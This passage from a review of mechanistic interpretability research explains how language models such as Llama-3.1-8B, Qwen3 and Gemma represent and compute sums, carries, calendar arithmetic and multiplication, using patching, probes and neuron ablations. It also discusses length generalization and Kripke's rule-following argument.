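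The DAS results don't show what the answer subspace contains, either. In *Finding Alignments*, a subspace that seemed to represent a logical relation between two words turned out to consist of representations of the individual words. In the months task, a subspace containing 14 would pass the same test as one containing February, since later layers could convert 14 into February.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

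To distinguish these two possibilities, Feucht and colleagues patched activations between tasks. They combined the answer subspaces for months and ordinary addition, then copied the activations in that combined subspace from a month question into an addition problem. If the subspace contained only the answer month, the patch could not distinguish 3 from 15, because both correspond to March.

The model instead tended to output the sum before wraparound. A patch from "six months after August" produced 14, and prompts whose sums were 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. The patches never raised the probability of any month. They gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too large as correct.

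The patch also recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions on questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into the right month, which is June in this example.

The answers that were 100 too large are consistent with the model using decimal circles, since 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are never that large.

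They also patched in the other direction, from plain addition into the cyclic tasks. For example, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month question should make the model answer February. These patches succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model correctly answers normal questions with sums of that size. The model repeated the inserted number only in the hours task, where the answers are also numbers.

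These exchanges are the best evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as numbers. The researchers trained the subspaces for each task separately, so training could not have tailored them to exchanges between tasks. The results also explain how the month circle can affect the answer even though the addition takes place elsewhere. Moving a point around the circle changes the starting month, which the model then adds as a number.

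### Errors after December

Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't add months on a circle. If it did, finding the month four months after November would be no harder than finding the month four months after January, since both are rotations by 120 degrees. But the model did worse when the sum passed the end of one cycle, and worse still when it passed the end of the second.

| Task | Sum in first cycle | Sum in second cycle | Sum in third cycle |
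|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

For months, these ranges are 1 to 12, 13 to 24 and 25 to 36. The decline is consistent with a model that adds first and converts afterwards, although larger offsets may also be harder for other reasons.

This difficulty doesn't always appear. Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, on 144 month questions, 78 of which pass December, and it got 143 right. Their prompts were worded differently, and they took the highest-scoring month as the model's answer. The errors are therefore less reliable evidence than the patches between tasks.

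### Steering months with waves from ordinary sums

Feucht and colleagues next asked whether the sum in a calendar question has the same periodic form as the sum in ordinary addition. They trained linear probes on prompts of the form "a+b=" to recover the sine and cosine of the sum for every period $T$ up to 150. In the middle layers, the probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods, the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring values of $T$. The researchers focused on periods of 50 and 100 partly because these fit a decimal system.

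They then used these probes to change the answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. To change it to 6, they moved the activation to the angle for 6 on each circle, for example from 252 to 216 degrees on the $T = 10$ circle. The model should then answer June instead of July. On average, steering at layer 18 shifted probability to the intended answers in every task, even though the probes' training data contained no months, weekdays or hours.

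Feucht and colleagues had to intervene strongly, making each circle's radius ten times its normal size. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at their usual strength. Steering worked for most targets with the prompt "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The researchers take this as a sign that the periodic features in layer 18 don't fully override later computation.

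Weekdays were harder to interpret because they have no obvious numbering. When the researchers patched weekday questions into sums, the results were 4 higher than they expected with Monday as 1, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and they have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and the researchers steered weekdays only on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, where 10 and 0 share a point. But those circles can't be enough to determine the day, because with Monday as 5, a sum of 6 means Tuesday and a sum of 16 means Friday, and both sums have the same last digit.

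### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues looked at what each neuron in the layer 18 MLP writes to the residual stream. If $d$ is the direction a neuron writes, its score is the fraction of that direction's length that lies in the answer subspace:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^\top d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

For ordinary addition, the subspace has 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would score about 0.06. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above it. On the other tasks, 16 neurons scored above the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one from the hours task.

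The neurons' activity varies periodically with the sum, and the neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes mainly to the plane that the probes had found for its period. Grouping the neurons only by the directions of their output weights gave the same clusters.

Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons by setting their activations to zero, and then by zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead. They also reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activations. The calendar and clock rows in the table cover offsets of up to one cycle.

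| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

For ordinary addition, removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The large loss therefore doesn't come from disturbing the layer in general. But the 28 neurons aren't a complete circuit for addition, since the rest of the model was intact in both tests. Accuracy also stayed well above chance without them, so other components must contribute.

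With only the 28 neurons, most errors occurred when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded neurons with long periods, which would help distinguish large sums.

### How a gated neuron multiplies

Llama's gated MLPs can compute the products that the clock algorithm needs. If a neuron's two weighted sums of the residual stream $h$ are $x = g\cdot h$, the gate, and $y = u\cdot h$, the neuron adds

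$$\text{SiLU}(x)\,y\,d, \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

to the stream. SiLU is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $x$ is large and negative. One neuron therefore gives a distorted product of $x$ and $y$, but two neurons can give an exact one. If the second neuron reads $-x$ and $-y$ and writes in the same direction, the total is

$$\text{SiLU}(x)\,y - \text{SiLU}(-x)\,y = xy.$$

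With $x = \cos(wa)$ and $y = \cos(wb)$, this is one of the products in the clock's formula.

Feucht and colleagues found two patterns in how the 28 neurons depend on their inputs. In a "split" neuron, the gate depends mostly on one input and the other weighted sum depends mostly on the second input. In the hours task, for instance, the gate of neuron 8887 opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other weighted sum is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both conditions hold for "six hours after 15:00", and the answer, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

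In a "mixed" neuron, both readings respond to both inputs. Neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, is mixed. It responds the same way to seven months after June and seven hours after 06:00, and it also responds to 16:00, ten hours later, so by layer 18 the model seems to treat June as 6. A mixed neuron can also produce the clock's products, as when a network squares the sum of two waves, but other neurons then have to cancel the unwanted terms.

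About 17 of the 28 neurons were split in the hours task, whereas all 28 were mixed in ordinary addition. A neuron counted as split if each of its two readings overlapped at least 50% more with one input than with the other. The two readings didn't have to favour different inputs, so some of the neurons counted as split may read the same input twice.

### Adding the outputs as arrows

No single neuron has to write the correct position on a circle. One can draw each neuron's output as an arrow in the plane for that neuron's period. The activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses its direction.

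An invented example for $T = 5$ shows how several arrows can produce the right angle. Suppose three neurons write arrows at 72, 144 and 216 degrees, the positions of 1, 2 and 3. If their activations are 0.6, 1 and 0.6, the arrows add up to an arrow at 144 degrees, which represents a remainder of 2. If the activations are 0.9, 1 and 0.5, the total is at about 129 degrees. This is still closer to 144 than to any other remainder's position, so the answer is still 2.

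Feucht and colleagues plotted the real arrows for "four hours after 18:00", whose sum is 22. The correct angles are 0 degrees at $T = 2$, 144 at $T = 5$, 72 at $T = 10$ and 36 at $T = 20$. In each plane, the arrows of that period's neurons added up to an arrow pointing at approximately the correct angle.

They also tried removing only the two neurons with a period of 2, which write in opposite directions for odd and even sums. Probability then moved from the correct month to neighbouring months, whose numbers have the wrong parity. This is direct evidence from a pretrained model for Zhou and colleagues' argument that a short period helps to separate neighbouring answers.

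### Whether this is the clock algorithm

The neurons could multiply in the way the clock requires, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons calculate the clock's exact formula. A split neuron also resembles an entry in a lookup table. Neuron 8887, for example, could follow two smooth waves or store the rule that remainders of 0 and 1 give 1.

A table with one neuron per entry is unlikely because there are too few neurons. For remainders mod 5, such a table would need 25 entries if the order of the starting hour and the offset mattered, or 15 if it didn't. Feucht and colleagues found only six neurons with this period, so each must contribute to many combinations, as a wave would.

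Six gated neurons would be just enough for an exact clock on one circle. If the two numbers have coordinates $(p, q)$ and $(r, s)$, their sum's position can be computed from three products, $r(p+q)$, $p(s-r)$ and $q(r+s)$, each of which takes two neurons. The first minus the third gives $pr - qs$, the cosine of the summed angle, and the first plus the second gives $ps + qr$, its sine. Nobody has shown that Llama's six neurons are arranged like this, however, and their output only approximates the correct angle.

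The mixed neurons make the model's method harder to distinguish from the pizza algorithm. In ordinary addition, every neuron multiplies two readings, each of which already combines the two numbers. This resembles the pizza algorithm, which adds the two positions and then applies a nonlinear function. In the hours task, many of the same neurons read the inputs separately, which is more like the clock algorithm.

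Researchers could test for the clock by fitting waves of the starting value and the offset to each neuron's two readings. If the model stayed accurate when the fitted values replaced the readings, they could expand the products and check whether some terms match the clock's formula and the rest cancel.

Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how later layers turn 14 into February, the step at which the model seems to make many of its mistakes. They also studied only forward offsets in one model, which might use a different mechanism for "four months before July". No one has run the same test for a decimal sum on Mistral, in which Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer.

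## How far does the account extend beyond short sums?

Most of the evidence so far comes from pairs of numbers that each fit in one token. With longer numbers, a model also has to match digits with the same place value and pass carries from one token to another.

### What changes when a number is split

A tokenizer that splits numbers into three-digit groups from the left turns 1,234,567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89,012 into 890 and 12. The units digits fall in groups of different lengths, 7 and 12, and no group in one number covers the same places as a group in the other. With one token per digit, each token covers a single place, but the model still processes the number from the left and can't determine which place a digit occupies until the number ends.

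Carries cause a different problem, because they start on the right while models write their answers from the left. For example, 2,718 + 1,281 is 3,999, but 2,718 + 1,284 is 4,002. Before it writes the first digit, the model has to work out whether a carry from the units column will reach the thousands column.

A helix representing the whole sum would avoid carrying, as it does for short sums, but the numbers on it would be much closer together. On a circle for $T = 10{,}000$, neighbouring numbers are 0.036 degrees apart, so a tiny error in the angle would turn 3,999 into 4,000.

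### Separate neurons for separate digits

A model could instead work out each digit of the answer separately. *Modular Arithmetic* reports groups of neurons that do this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The Llama and OLMo models have a single token for each three-digit number, so their tokenizers don't force them to work digit by digit.

The researchers gave every MLP neuron a Fisher score for each digit position. For example, a neuron scores highly for the units position if it responds similarly to all problems with 7 + 1 in the units column and differently to problems with other units digits. The neurons that scored above a threshold for a position formed the circuit for that position.

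They then swapped one circuit's activations between problems. In their example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the units digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often a swap changed only the intended digit, for pairs of additions with the same first number.

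| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps often failed, but when they had an effect, it was mostly on the right digit. But the circuits are very large. In Llama 3 8B, they include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, whereas *Arithmetic in the Wild* traced much of Llama-3.1-8B's addition to 28 neurons.

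The paper reports that additions with carries use the same mechanisms, but the results above come from problems without carries. In such problems, each digit of the answer depends only on the digits in its own column. A neuron that follows a smooth wave with $T = 100$ would then look like a tens neuron, because all sums with the same tens digit lie within 33 degrees of each other on that circle. The swap results are therefore consistent with both separate digit circuits and circles with different periods.

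### The order of events across layers

Yan trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the last token before the answer, to find out at which layer each kind of information becomes readable.

| Information | Layer (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Whether the problem has the form $a+b$, $b+a$ or $a+a$, with $a$ the larger number | about 14 |
| Whether each column produces a carry | about 19 |
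| The sum | about 19 |
| The separate digits of the sum | about 28 |
| The correct answer ranks first under the logit lens | 23 to 31 |

The addition taught in school starts with the total of each column and then deals with the carries. Yan probed for the whole sum, not column totals, and found that the sum became readable at about the same depth as the carries. These results give no sign that the model works through the columns in turn. This depth is close to layer 18, where *Arithmetic in the Wild* found the addition neurons in a later version of the model.

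The gap between the sum and its digits may come from the probes. Each sum probe chose among ten neighbouring answers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. The digit probes had the harder task of recognising a digit across all three-digit sums. Each three-digit number is a single token in this model, so the order describes what happens within one forward pass, not how a carry moves from one token to the next.

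### Ten clusters and a continuous carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied sums that span many tokens. They had Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, add three ten-digit numbers, and they examined its last layer just before it wrote the fifth digit of the answer. They found similar patterns in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT.

They describe each column by its raw sum, the total of its digits before any carry, and by the carry from the column to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds column has a raw sum of 5 and an incoming carry of 1. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

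Wen and colleagues mapped the activations in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write, and each cluster split into three groups by carry. Points with the same raw sum formed what the researchers call an iso-raw-sum trajectory, a path through neighbouring clusters. For a raw sum ending in 1, the path runs from the digit 1 with no carry to 2 with a carry of 1, then to 3 with a carry of 2.

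Positions along a path changed smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential,

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots,$$

where $r_j$ is the raw sum of the column $j$ places to the right. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, $\Phi$ is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The same value comes from adding everything to the right of the column, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1.

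Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds down. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was $\sigma = 0.05$. At $\Phi = 1.51$ the formula predicts almost no errors, but at 1.96 it predicts an error about 21% of the time.

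The measured error rates did rise sharply near whole numbers. The formula explained 80% of their variation in Qwen3-4B and about 70% in the other two models. In one of the paper's examples, the digits to the right of the millions column added up to 899,060, so $\Phi$ was 0.899 and there was nothing to carry. The model carried a 1 anyway and wrote 1,315,289,000,060 instead of 1,315,288,899,060. The fitted $\sigma$ grew with the number of addends, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

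The formula also shows why 2,718 + 1,281 and 2,718 + 1,284 are hard to tell apart. For the first digit, $\Phi$ is 0.999 in the first sum and 1.002 in the second. With an error of 0.05, the model would be close to guessing that digit, though the error is probably smaller for numbers this short. A model that passed exact carries from column to column would not have this difficulty.

Probe results support the idea that carries are the main weakness. Qwen3-4B itself wrote 86.3% of the digits correctly. Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of the digits right when they combined a probe for the raw sum with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined a probe for the carry potential with the true raw sum.

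### Whether this geometry is a helix

In their discussion, Wen and colleagues describe the geometry as helical because the clusters for 0 and 9 lie far apart, whereas on a circle they would be adjacent. But they didn't fit circles or measure periods. A chain of ten clusters with separate ends looks more like a line than a circle with $T = 10$. It could also be one turn of a helix stretched along its axis, so the finding is compatible with a helix but is not evidence for one.

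A helix that depended only on the sum also wouldn't explain why each cluster divides by carry. A raw sum of 5 with a carry potential of 1.51 and a raw sum of 6 with a potential of 0.51 both put the hundreds column at 6.51, so any line or circle based on the sum alone would place them at the same point. Qwen3-4B represents them at different points, so it must retain some information about how it reached the digit.

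The choice of layer also matters, because activations in the last layer have to separate the ten digit tokens however the model adds. Wen and colleagues pushed last-layer activations from the average for "4 with a carry of 1" towards the average for "5 with a carry of 2". This changed the output from 4 to 5, and activations near the boundary needed a smaller push. But a push towards the cluster for 5 this close to the output would favour the token 5 whether or not the direction represents a carry.

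### The same numbers in text and images

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond the Readout* whether a model's representation of an answer depends on how the model reaches it. They tested Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images, on additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99. Each problem appeared once as text and once as a picture of that text.

For each of the four combinations, they used distributed alignment search to learn a 22-dimensional subspace in layer 43 of 48. Replacing one problem's activations within the subspace with another's made the model give the second problem's answer 69% to 86% of the time. They then applied the subspace trained on one combination to another, and compared its effect with that of the subspace trained on the second combination.

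| Subspace reused for | Effect recovered directly | After a rotation and change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| The other operation, same format | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| The other format, same operation | 53.2% | 91.4% |

The rotation here turns the whole arrangement of numbers rather than moving one number around a circle. Numbers in text and images therefore share an arrangement, but it lies along partly different directions. The step from one number to another was also shorter with images, about 0.65 times as long as with text.

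Gemma writes a two-digit answer as two tokens, so Juan and colleagues could test what the model has computed before it writes the first. They divided each subspace into 9 dimensions that affect the scores of the ten digits and 13 that don't. In one experiment, they took the 9 dimensions from a problem whose answer was 52 and the other 13 from a problem whose answer was 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but then tended to write 7. Across many such pairs, the second digit matched the answer to the problem that supplied the 13 dimensions in 77.6% of cases.

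For two-digit answers, Gemma therefore computes the units digit before it writes the tens digit, although it could compute the units in a later pass. Juan and colleagues found the same split in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

Periodic features played a smaller role in Gemma than in Llama. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered only 23% of the subspace's effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Tokenization could explain this, since Llama, unlike Gemma, writes these answers as single tokens, but the models differ in many other ways. Layer 43 is also close to the output, so Gemma might use circles in earlier layers. The hidden dimensions had the same geometry when the model only repeated a number, so they show how Gemma stores a result but not how it adds.

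### Multiplication

Each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits. In 37 × 25, the tens column combines 3 × 5 and 7 × 2 with a carry of 3 from the units. The total is 32, so the model has to write 2 and carry 3. With longer numbers, the middle columns combine more pairs, from positions farther apart.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, analyzed a small transformer that could multiply two four-digit numbers. They had trained it specifically for this task, so it was not a general language model. The training examples at first included the intermediate steps of each calculation, which the researchers gradually removed. A network trained only on problems and answers failed to learn the task.

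In the successful network, attention collected pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions, where later layers could retrieve it. The network's representations of the digits had a Fourier structure. Along their three main directions, they formed a prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other. The position around a pentagon corresponds to a circle with $T = 5$, and the choice of pentagon gives the parity, which has $T = 2$. Together they identify the digit, as the fast circles do in pretrained models.

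An attention head that attended to two digits added their representations with different weights, so each pair had its own point. This only recorded the pair, and later layers still had to compute the product. The network trained on answers alone lacked both this structure and the long-range connections. Such a network learned to multiply when Bai and colleagues added a training signal for the running total of each column.

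The study shows that Fourier features for digits can support multiplication when training encourages a network to keep track of intermediate results, but not that pretrained models multiply this way. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma's representations for multiplication were spread over the intermediate layers and changed with depth.

### Counting characters in a line

A pretrained model also has to track quantities that don't appear as numbers in the text. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, for example, it must decide whether the next word fits on the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this even though it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

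The model keeps a count of the characters since the last line break. As the count rises, its representation in the residual stream moves along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Like the circles in a helix, the twists keep neighbouring counts apart, and they use fewer dimensions than a separate direction for every count would. But the curve doesn't close or repeat at a fixed step, so the representation is not periodic.

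A similar curve represents the width of the line. To compare the two, certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at an offset. Circles make the principle easier to see. Suppose the count $m$ lies at the angle $wm$ and the width $n$ at $wn$. If a head rotates the count by a further angle $wd$, the dot product of the two points is

$$\cos(w(n - m - d)),$$

which is highest when exactly $d$ characters remain. Attention scores are dot products, so a head can make this comparison directly. Several heads with different offsets together give an estimate of the remaining space, which the model compares with the length of the next word.

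The comparison in effect subtracts by rotation, much as the clock algorithm adds by rotation. This suggests that pretrained models can use rotations on curved representations even without a decimal period. But the model only has to determine whether a word fits, so it doesn't need to turn the difference into an exact number.

### Does a periodic representation amount to following a rule?

On a circle with $T = 10$, adding two angles gives the correct last digit of the sum of any two whole numbers, however long. But to add long numbers in full, a model has to apply that step to every column, with the right digits lined up and the right carry each time.

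Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested whether better periodic information leads to that kind of generalization. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.2-1B to add numbers with up to 15 digits. One version received only ordinary text, while the other also received wave codes similar to those in FoNE and extra training to predict digits, carries and answer length.

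Linear probes then predicted the sum's residue mod 10 at the point where the model starts its answer, with 12.7% accuracy in the ordinary version, barely above chance, and 84.8% in the other. Yet both versions failed on numbers only a few digits longer than those in training. The table also includes Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on numbers with up to 20 digits.

| Model and training | Within the training lengths | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
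|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, wave codes and extra training | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, wave codes and extra training | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, labels for each digit's column | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The labels in the last row contain no information about residues or carries. They only help the model line up the digits, yet they helped more on the longest numbers than the wave codes did. Digit alignment therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

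Barman and colleagues conclude that a model can acquire useful arithmetic geometry without learning a procedure that works for longer numbers. But the probes used only numbers from 0 to 999, so they don't show whether the residue information was still present for the numbers where the model failed. The improvement was also limited, as probes for the residue mod 100 were right only 9.6% of the time. The longest period in the wave codes was $10^{12}$ by default, so the codes didn't represent the leading digits of a 16-digit number. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate a failure to represent long numbers from a failure to add them.

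Giving a model the addition procedure didn't make it reliable on long sums either. Barman and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's separate reasoning mode, gave the model a column-by-column procedure and asked it to write down every step. It got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Of the 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model wrote steps that would have led to 100,000 but gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it must have reached that answer some other way.

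The paper connects these results to an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite set of past answers can settle which rule the person was following. Barman and colleagues infer that success on a fixed test, even one with unfamiliar problems, doesn't establish that a model has learned a rule. This point would also apply to a model that never failed, so the evidence against these models comes from their errors on longer numbers.

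In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) look inside a model, instead of at its test results, for reasons to trust it. They argue that we can't predict how a model will handle a new case from its track record, but we can from a mechanism that persists from case to case. Their main example is the circuit that Llama-3.1-8B uses for ordinary sums as well as for months, weekdays and hours. They regard it as a general and reliable algorithm, and so as a reason to trust the model on additions it hasn't seen.

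Their two conditions are that the model continues to use the circuit and that the circuit controls the output. They think both matter because language models contain many mechanisms of uneven quality, which can serve as backups for one another or override one another. Llama's calendar errors illustrate the second condition, since the model often had the right sum internally but still named the wrong month.

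*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that removing 28 neurons damaged all four tasks it tested, which gives Queloz and Beckmann's conclusion good causal support in those cases. But their claim that the circuit can handle any kind of addition goes beyond this evidence, which covers ordinary sums of numbers up to 100 in one model. The circuit's circles also represent 14 and 114 identically. In Kripke's terms, the circuit alone is therefore consistent with both addition and a rule that matches addition only for small numbers.

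"Unseen case" also has a different meaning in each paper. For Queloz and Beckmann, it is mainly a new problem or subject with numbers of familiar size, where a shared circuit is a good reason to expect success. For Barman and colleagues, it is a longer number, which also requires the model to align groups of digits and pass carries along them. Nobody has tested whether Llama uses the same 28 neurons for each group of digits in a long addition. If it does, its failures on long numbers would come from lining up the groups and passing carries between them, and its rule for a single step could still be sound.
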